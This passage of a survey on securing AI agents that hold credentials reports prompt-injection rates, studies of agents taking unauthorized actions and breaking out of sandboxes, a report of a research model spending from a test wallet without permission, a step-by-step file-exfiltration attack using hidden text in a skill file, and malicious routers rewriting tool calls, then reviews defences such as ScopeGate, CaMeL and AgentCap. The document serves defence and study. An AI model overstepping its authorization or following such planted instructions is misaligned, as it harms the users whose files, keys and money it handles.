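Screening by Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 tries without those safeguards, so the setting made more difference than the screening.

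Low rates also add up across targets. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance of acting on it, about ten will.

### Rates for more recent models

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better again. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives these rates from another Gray Swan test, in which the attacker had 15 tries:

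| Model | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in a test of that size. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety.

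OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports progress, describing the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for agents with credentials, because these agents spend much of their time reading such material.

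These results may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out in the autumn. A new version can be more or less resistant than the last, and the place to check is its system card. The card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents (reviewed by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

A low success rate for prompt injection does not imply a low rate for memory injection. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but memory injection worked more than half the time. Anthropic lists memory poisoning as a growing threat because agents now keep more material between sessions, and it expects that developers will need to screen this material when a session begins.

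*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September 2026 system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 resists indirect prompt injection better than before, but that its tendency to accept claims of authorization it can't verify is a relative weakness. This weakness is directly relevant to forged records. The supposed administrator's order in the Discord attack was a claim of this kind.

### Misuse without an attacker

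A model can also misuse a credential when nobody has tampered with its context. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed what their user allowed. They collected 44 real cases of this and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account.

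The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). Completing the task didn't indicate good behaviour either, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorized action.

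One study compared malicious injections with ordinary sources of pressure across 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks. The agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressure.

| Model | Ordinary pressure | Malicious injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | **23.5%** | **17.6%** |

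A likely reason is that developers have trained models to distrust text that looks like an attack, and ordinary pressure doesn't look like one. But the pairs don't include a version with no pressure at all, so some of the overstepping in both columns might have happened anyway.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressure, so the rate on everyday work is probably lower. Many of the actions were also minor, and 36.6% of the cases came from tasks in which overstepping caused no direct harm. However, the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed beforehand, and an agent may have overstepped in ways they didn't foresee.

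Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The researchers didn't assign agents to ask, so more cautious agents may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The simulated user also always answered and refused every unauthorized proposal, which real users may not do.

Newer models have improved on at least one form of this problem. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models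 that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Screening can catch some of these actions too. Claude Code's automatic mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user, stops about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours. Outside such tests, OpenAI has reported that one of its research models spent from a test cryptocurrency wallet without permission, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

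## Where does the isolation itself fail?

The isolation around a plugin's secrets is sometimes faulty, usually because its builders trusted something they shouldn't have, such as an address, a local tool or the company that relays messages to the model. Training the model to resist hostile text doesn't fix these faults. If a wallet plugin signs a bad transfer without revealing its key, the isolation has still held.

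### Files sent to an approved address

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs Claude's code in a virtual machine that can reach only certain internet domains. As Willison (2026) explains, the list of domains is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending the user's data to an attacker. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a way around it in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released the product:

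1. A user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file from the internet that claims to be a skill. It contains hidden instructions in tiny white text on a white background.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. The hidden text tells Claude to upload the largest file to Anthropic's own file service, and supplies an API key from the attacker's Anthropic account.
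5. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork didn't ask the user for approval at any step. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which resists injections better. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

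The network proxy allowed the upload because it was going to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs. The agent uploaded the user's files with the attacker's API key, so the attack didn't depend on the user's credentials and hiding them made no difference. If the folder had contained a file of passwords, the attacker could have taken that too.

Anthropic concluded that it had misunderstood its allowlist. It had treated each entry as a destination that Claude may contact, but an entry also gives Claude access to every function available at that address. Permitting `api.anthropic.com` therefore permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

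Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the session's own token. The proxy rejects the attacker's key and blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't put this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it.

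A broker can also restrict a key to particular functions. fnox's *Credential proxy* inserts a key only when the domain, method, path and header of a request all match a rule. This limits what an agent can do with the owner's key, but it might not have stopped the Cowork upload, which didn't need that key.

An allowlist can also permit hosts that the user doesn't know about. In April 2026, Pluto Security set up a Managed Agents sandbox that was supposed to reach only `api.github.com`. The company found six more permitted hosts, including Anthropic's API, a staging version of it and the error-reporting service `sentry.io`. None of the six appeared in the configuration that Anthropic returned to the user.

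Anthropic needs some of these hosts to run the service, but each one adds functions that an attacker might use. The hosts would matter even more for a stored key with Anthropic's "unrestricted" setting, because the key could be sent to any host that the company still adds.

Pluto Security also found the sandbox's network token in its environment variables, where any program could read it, along with the full list of permitted hosts. An attacker could use the list to decide where to send stolen data. The token was less useful, because the proxy refused it when the testers tried it from another container. The testers also failed to bypass the proxy by removing its settings or connecting directly to the internet.

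### A proxy that sent out its own keys

LiteLLM is an open-source proxy that lets a company reach many model providers through one address. It stores the providers' API keys and gives users separate "virtual" keys, so it is a credential broker for model access.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in August 2026. Any user with a valid login could add a parameter that redirected a request to a server of their choice, and the proxy would send the provider's real key with it.

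LiteLLM checked for such parameters using a list of forbidden ones, but the list was incomplete and the check didn't look at parameters nested inside other fields. The developers had fixed a similar flaw in April, in which the proxy blocked the `api_base` parameter but missed it when it was nested inside `user_config`. A list of permitted parameters would have been safer, because the proxy would then reject any parameter the list's author hadn't thought of.

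An agent with a virtual key is also a user with a valid login, so a prompt injection could in principle have made it send the request and given the attacker a key that the agent never had. LiteLLM has released fixed versions, but upgrading doesn't invalidate a key that was already stolen. Crosley therefore advises owners to replace their provider keys if anyone they didn't fully trust had access to an affected proxy.

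A redirect could cause a similar leak if the broker follows it with the key still attached. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, but they recommend that developers prevent this kind of leak.

### Credentials that the broker doesn't cover

Most brokers work by changing web requests. A program usually connects to a database through a different protocol, with a password in a setting such as `DATABASE_URL`, so the broker has no web request to change.

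Superserve, a platform for hosting agents, says in its documentation that its proxy handles API keys, but that database addresses and signing secrets go into environment variables, which the agent can read. One of its examples is `JWT_SECRET`, a common name for the secret that an application uses to sign its users' login tokens. Anyone who reads such a secret may be able to log in as any user, so the credentials left outside the proxy can be more valuable than the API keys it handles.

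For owners who need to hide a database password, Superserve suggests a connection proxy or a secret manager that the agent calls over the web. The connection proxy is the better choice because it can log in to the database itself, while a secret manager that returns the password would expose it to the agent.

SSH keys have the same problem, and Docker's sandboxes avoid it by receiving signatures instead of keys. Docker enables this by default for many sandboxes. An attacker who controls the code in one could still use those signatures to log in to any server that accepts the owner's keys and that the network rules allow.

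*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes that the broker carry out the SSH action itself. The agent would request a specific action on a server and never receive a general power to sign. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and SSH abuse.

Repository tokens are often an exception to the isolation too. In Managed Agents, Anthropic wires them into the local copy of Git instead of keeping them in its vault. The vault also protects only the credentials that the owner stores there. Pluto Security confirmed that the agent can read anything in its environment variables, mounted files or system prompt.

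### Tools and settings outside the boundary

Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic later moved them out onto the user's computer because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes had to talk to other local programs, such as databases.

Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software users install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine still confines the code Claude writes, but not the servers Claude calls. A server with access to the user's files can probably read the key files that the virtual machine was supposed to protect.

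Managed Agents has a similar gap for custom tools, which run in the customer's own application. Claude only requests the call, and the application executes it with its own permissions. Neither the sandbox nor the vault protects the application from harmful arguments in the call.

An agent may also have two routes to the same action. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls, but only if the agent sends them through it. If the agent also has a built-in shell, it can use the shell to do what the gateway would have refused. The paper offers three repairs, from weakest to strongest:

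- A program checks the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in shell, file or web tools overlap with the gateway.
- The agent runs on a network where the gateway is the only way out, with none of the host's files available.
- The gateway holds all the credentials and inserts them only after it has authorized a call.

With the last repair, a tool that bypasses the gateway has no long-lived credential to steal. It could still do damage that doesn't require one, such as deleting local files.

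Some attacks succeed before the boundary is in place. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder, but it used to read the folder's settings first. An attacker could put a command called a hook in those settings, and it ran as soon as a developer opened the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had answered. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads or runs anything from the project.

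### Secrets that come back in a response

A permitted call can also bring a secret into the sandbox, for example when an error message repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy masks the custom secrets it recognises. If a response arrives in parts or in an encoding the proxy doesn't support, the proxy returns an error instead of passing the response on. fnox replaces a repeated key with its placeholder.

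Both filters search for secrets supplied to them in advance, so they can't detect a new one. Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud accounts with an owner's key that can create more keys. The agent requests a new key, the broker authenticates the request, and the service returns the new key as ordinary text. If the tool passes this text to the model, the key enters the context and can spread to logs and memory, like the pasted accounting key. Revoking the owner's key may not disable the new one.

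There seems to be no public record of an incident like this, so this argument is based on how the filters work. The documentation does show that developers have considered a special case, OAuth sign-in, in which the service issues new tokens. Docker's proxy normally keeps these tokens on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder. It has to locate the tokens in the response, so it supports only providers that return the longer-lived token in a field named `refresh_token`. A broker could handle other new keys similarly, but it would have to be configured for the way each service returns them.

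Some returned secrets, such as signed URLs, don't look like keys. A signed URL is a web address that includes permission to do something, such as download a private file, and it usually works for anyone who has it until it expires. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing signed URLs from logs, along with passwords and cookies. But a model may need the URL to finish its task, so removing it from the context isn't always practical.

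### Routers between the agent and the model

Many agents connect to models through a router, a service that accepts requests at one address and forwards them to different model providers. Developers use routers to save money, switch models easily or reach providers that don't serve their region.

The router's connections to the client and the provider are both encrypted, but the router decrypts each request and response, so it can read and change them. Routers can also forward requests to other routers, which the developer may not know about.

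In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers by connecting a sandboxed coding agent to each one and running every tool call that came back. They also sent planted credentials through the routers and watched for anyone using those credentials.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
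| Hid such changes until certain conditions were met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. The rates don't apply to all routers. The researchers bought the paid ones from online marketplaces and shops, collected the free ones from public communities, and didn't study routers that companies run for themselves.

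The counts could also be too low. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and another changed tool calls only in Rust or Go projects where the agent could act without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may misbehave under conditions that the researchers never triggered.

An honest router can also expose its users. The researchers set up poorly secured decoy routers, and outsiders started sending other people's traffic through them. The decoys received 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of those sessions (91%) the agent could run commands without approval. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

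### Why an altered tool call defeats a hidden key

Credential isolation doesn't stop a router from changing a tool call. It helps against a router that only reads, because the router can't copy a key that never enters the context and so never passes through it.

With a prompt injection, the attacker changes the context $C$, and the model produces a bad call. A malicious router can leave the context alone. The model $M$ produces a correct call $a$, the router $R$ replaces it with $a'$, and the plugin signs the replacement with the private key $K$:

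$$a = M(C), \qquad a' = R(a), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_K(a')$$

For example, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier, and the model writes a call with the supplier's address. The router replaces that address with its own. The plugin receives a well-formed call and cannot detect the change. The key stays secret throughout, and even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not prevent the substitution.

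*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) compared this attack with prompt injection on a general benchmark for agents. Altering the response misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, while prompt injection did so in 42.6%. In the altered runs, the agent still completed the user's task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each one into recorded runs of three programming tasks, for 1,200 attacks per configuration. The agents blocked none of the attacks.

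More restrictive settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the router added its call after the model had answered. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but they sent that request through the same router. The researchers didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the results don't show how many attacks a user would have caught.

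They then added outside checks to Claude Code: an allowlist of domains and software packages, and reviewer models that the agent contacted directly rather than through the router. The table gives the share of attacks that each check blocked, for the crudest and the most carefully disguised versions.

| Check | Response simply replaced | Response rewritten to hide the change |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 30.8% |
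| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 39.1% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 50.8% |

The checks also blocked harmless actions. With Kimi as the reviewer, harmless actions made up about half of all blocked actions in three of the four attack versions.

Liu and colleagues got a much better result from an allowlist, which blocked every attack in their main test. But according to Crosley, those attacks all downloaded from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package, which is what the allowlist checked for. When they hosted the harmful file on a permitted domain or placed it on the machine beforehand, every attack got through. Fu and colleagues also included attacks that only changed local files, which probably explains much of the difference.

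### Proving where a tool call came from

The simplest fix is to connect directly to the model provider. For developers who need a router, Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign each tool call. A small program on the agent's side would check the signature before the agent acted, so a router could still read and forward the call but couldn't change it unnoticed.

A signature over the whole response would cause false alarms, because honest routers often reformat it. The proposed scheme therefore signs a standardised version of only the parts that determine what the agent does. The checking program requires a signature on every response from a protected route, so a router can't avoid the check by removing the signature. Requests are signed too, because otherwise a router could add hostile text to a request and receive a bad call with a genuine signature.

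In tests on a widely used router, the system rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and it added almost no delay. The main obstacle is adoption, because the provider has to create the signatures. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that did so when they published their study in April.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this obstacle by changing the router. The part that handles messages runs in a secure enclave, which the router's operator can't read or alter. Before sending anything, the agent's software checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the code in the enclave. The operator can still manage accounts and billing, and the provider doesn't have to change anything.

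The design blocked all four kinds of router attack that Liu and colleagues defined, and added about six milliseconds to each request. It depends on sound hardware, and somebody has to inspect the enclave's 851 lines of code, since a fingerprint only proves which code is running. Like the signatures, it protects a tool call only after the model has written it. If a prompt injection has already misled the model, the harmful call reaches the plugin unchanged.

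## Who should decide whether a particular call may go ahead?

A bad tool call can come from a prompt injection, a false memory, a malicious router or an ordinary mistake by the model. Every such call has to pass through conventional software before it takes effect, and that software can block it. Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether a particular call with its specific argument values may go ahead.

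When an owner can list the acceptable values in advance, as with payout accounts, a fixed rule that the model can't change should decide. Such rules are much weaker when the agent has to choose among several acceptable values. Researchers have tried to address this weakness by tracking where each value came from.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Frameworks for building agents already control which tools a model can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. Gating can give an agent a refund tool and no payout tool, but it doesn't check whether a particular refund has the right amount and recipient. Many frameworks also check each call against a schema, which describes the arguments a tool accepts. But a schema that only requires the account to be text would accept an attacker's account, such as `acct_ATTACKER_999`.

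In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the packages had a default check that compares argument values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

| Package | Default checks | Values passed on without authorization |
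|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists; usually, the arguments have the right form | Any well-formed value |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Any value the model supplies |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a list; the Stripe key permits it | Amount, customer, payment and redirect address, among others |

Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain, for example, offers a component that prompts a person for approval, but developers have to install it.

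To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing a simulated merchant's payout account, along with a fixed model output that named an attacker's account. LangChain ran the tool and changed the account. A similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex.

The audit covers particular versions of the code, but not any checks that Stripe's servers may make. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the gap a software vulnerability, because the packages leave authorization to the developer. A developer who assumes the framework handles authorization will build a confused deputy.

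### ScopeGate's checks

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, is a small program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model itself. The operator (whoever runs the agent) writes ScopeGate's policy in advance.

Suppose a merchant's agent reads an email that claims to come from the finance department and gives a new payout account. The model believes it and calls `update_payout_account` with `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

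1. Scope: the tool must appear in the policy. The payout tool does, so the call continues.
2. Permitted values: if the operator has restricted an argument, its value must be on the operator's list. The verified set of payout accounts contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the operator's limit.
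4. Idempotency key: some calls need a unique label that lets the payment service recognise an accidental repeat. The label must come from the trusted software around the model.
5. Default deny: a call goes ahead only if it has passed every check, and any error counts as a refusal.

The email can change the account in the model's call but not the verified set. ScopeGate would also refuse the call if the model had made a mistake or if someone had trained a hidden backdoor into it.

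ScopeGate's protection depends on how complete the policy is. In the published algorithm, it doesn't check the value of an argument that the operator forgot to restrict. The idempotency check only requires that an idempotency key be present, so the payment service still has to reject repeated requests. The spending limit applies to each call separately, so an attacker could still make many small payments.

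### Test results and a bug

ScopeGate let through none of the 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to get past it. These calls used tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts.

In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. In the other rounds, the model produced malformed output nine times and made two legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

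The fixed tests also exposed a bug in an earlier prototype. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. The prototype refused an amount $a$ if it was above the limit $L$:

$$a > L \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse}$$

Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the prototype didn't refuse it. The corrected version instead states what it will accept:

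$$a \text{ is finite and } 0 \le a \le L \;\Rightarrow\; \text{continue}$$

NaN fails this test, and ScopeGate refuses the call. The flaw in LiteLLM's proxy was of the same kind.

This is a small test by one person, who designed the gate and wrote the fixed attacks. All the payments were simulated. The tests of legitimate use were even smaller. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless calls, but a gate that refuses a quarter of such calls would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). Mellafe Zuvic leaves longer attacks, timing attacks and attempts to poison the policy to future work.

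The rule's simplicity is the better reason for confidence. An account is either in the verified set or it isn't, and a reviewer can confirm from the code that ScopeGate checks this correctly.

### Why the model can't write the policy

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the merchant's agent could add accounts to the verified set, the fraudulent email could cause it to add the attacker's account and then request the payout. ScopeGate would find the account in the set and allow the call.

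The requirement also covers less obvious routes. A model might have drafted the policy months earlier, or supplied some of the values at the start of a session. The gate might fetch updates from a web address that the agent can write to. In each case, an attacker who influences the model may be able to influence the rule meant to constrain it.

This requirement is easy for a merchant with one payout account to meet, but much harder for a general-purpose assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent gets a new task in ordinary language each time, and something has to turn "pay the plumber" into a rule that software can enforce. A language model could do this, but nobody can yet prove that the resulting rule matches what the user meant.

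A possible compromise is to let a model interpret the user's request before it reads anything an attacker could have written. This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule but gives the attacker no obvious way to influence the result.

### A permitted value chosen for the wrong reason

Suppose the merchant has two approved suppliers, Acme and Birch. The user asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice, but someone has hidden text in the invoice that tells the agent to send the money to Birch. Birch's account is on the list, so a gate like ScopeGate allows the payment. The list records whom the merchant is willing to pay in general, not who should receive this payment.

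The system could catch the error if it recorded whether the recipient came from the user's request or the invoice. The user's request should be able to determine who gets paid. The invoice can supply the amount or a reference number, but it shouldn't be able to change the supplier. A value's provenance is the record of its origin, and information-flow control is the practice of tracking and restricting how values move through a system.

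### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known design of this kind for agents is CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) builds on CaMeL's code and describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing from the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
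2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A separate, quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy function that inspects the arguments and their labels. The function allows or refuses the call.

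An order in a channel message to delete Bob's files has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model has no tool for deleting anything. But the message could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that separating the two models fixes which calls run and in what order, but doesn't protect the values that go into them. They adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, but left out the policies because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. Without them, an attacker could put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website.

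CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to deal with bad values. In the example with Bob, a policy might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source. The address came from the channel, so the interpreter would refuse to send the message. It would refuse even if the address were correct, which makes the agent less useful.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a user may pass on a hostile prompt after a phishing attack. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, a phished employee passed on a prompt that sent out AWS credentials. A CaMeL planner would have treated sending the credentials as part of the user's request.

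### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely, even though they all come from AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in the original work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks (51%). Some of the failures came from poor plans rather than security refusals.

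In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent and with their own system, PACT. The table gives the share of harmless tasks that each completed.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
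| GPT-4o mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The agents completed 36% to 51% fewer tasks with CaMeL than without a defence. CaMeL stopped all 27 attacks in the test, but the undefended agents already withstood 24 to 26 of them, so the measured security gain comes from only one to three attacks per model.

The comparison may also be unfair to CaMeL. Fan and colleagues describe it as making one decision about a whole call, so untrusted text anywhere in an email would block it. But Nikolaou and colleagues show a CaMeL policy that inspects a single argument and refuses a new password unless it came from the user. If Fan and colleagues built a version that could only judge whole calls, it would have refused more legitimate calls than the original.

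PACT shows how much the finer approach can matter. It gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and each role has its own minimum level of trust. If a user asks for a summary of a web page to be emailed to their boss, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. When the agent combines two values with trust levels $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the result gets the lower one:

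$$\tau = \min(\tau_1, \tau_2)$$

An attacker therefore can't make a value trusted by passing it through several tools. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack when it tracked each value's origin from one step to the next, but only 80% when it didn't.

PACT needs accurate information about roles and origins, which is hard to produce automatically. On 20 real MCP tools, its software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4%. Wrong roles mostly caused legitimate calls to be blocked, while wrong origins mainly affected tasks that put web content into an email.

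### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines provenance with several other checks. An ordinary model does the planning, but the agent must obtain a signed permit for each call, and a separate gateway verifies the permit before the tool runs.

In their sample banking policy, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must have permission to check the balance first, and it must declare its purpose as either paying a bill or sending a payment. The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and an attacker could get the model to declare a suitable one.

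The policy marks certain arguments, such as the recipient, as sensitive and specifies which sources to trust. AgentCap checks the provenance of sensitive arguments and refuses any value supported only by untrusted material. For example, it would refuse an account number that appears only in the free text of a transaction record, but accept one that also appears in the user's request.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another public benchmark. The table gives the results with and without AgentCap.

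| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 45.6% → **5.1%** | 33.2% → **0%** |
| AgentDojo: user's tasks completed under attack | 73.6% → 74.9% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded | 23.2% → **8.6%** | 12.0% → **0%** |
| InjecAgent: user's tasks completed under attack | 74.1% → 62.2% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points, a much smaller drop than Fan and colleagues measured for CaMeL. The evidence of protection is also stronger, because the undefended agents failed so often.

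Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change what the agent wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or a source that it hadn't labelled as untrusted.

The policies probably fitted the benchmark better than most real policies would fit their tasks, because the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks. They did finalise the policies before running the tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

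Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, a system in which the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, it completed 68.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Its policies often permitted only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls that needed other values.

People make mistakes in policies too. AgentCap includes a program that looks for contradictions between rules. In a customer-service policy, it found a deletion tool that no agent could use, because the tool required another permission and the policy prohibited combining the two.

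An attacker who can't steal money from an agent protected by AgentCap could still disable the agent by provoking calls that AgentCap refuses. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would stop payments until the agent had completed about 79 normal actions. After three refusals in a row, AgentCap confines the agent to a sandbox.

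### Comparing the value with the request

Provenance may not solve the problem of Acme and Birch. Suppose AgentCap's policy treats the merchant's supplier directory as trusted, and the directory contains both account numbers. If the hidden text in the invoice causes the model to pay Birch, the check would probably accept Birch's account number because it appears in the directory.

The model could also choose Birch with no attacker involved, perhaps because the directory is out of date. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such values trusted but unauthorized. Its system, IntentFlow, turns the user's request into a list of what the user authorized, then compares the sensitive values in each call with that list and checks where they came from.

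A set of 50 test cases covers calls in which the wrong value comes from trusted material. In one, the user asks the agent to write to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory.

| Check | Wrong calls allowed (of 50) | Legitimate tasks allowed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance alone | 50 | 50 |
| Allowlist, in the style of Progent | 39 | 46 |
| Exact match with the request, in the style of CaMeL | 0 | 34 |
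| IntentFlow | 0 | 50 |

The exact-match check refused legitimate tasks because people say "my manager" rather than the manager's address. IntentFlow looks up such phrases in a directory that the researchers compiled by hand. In a separate test on database and web addresses, IntentFlow often couldn't resolve the name and allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests.

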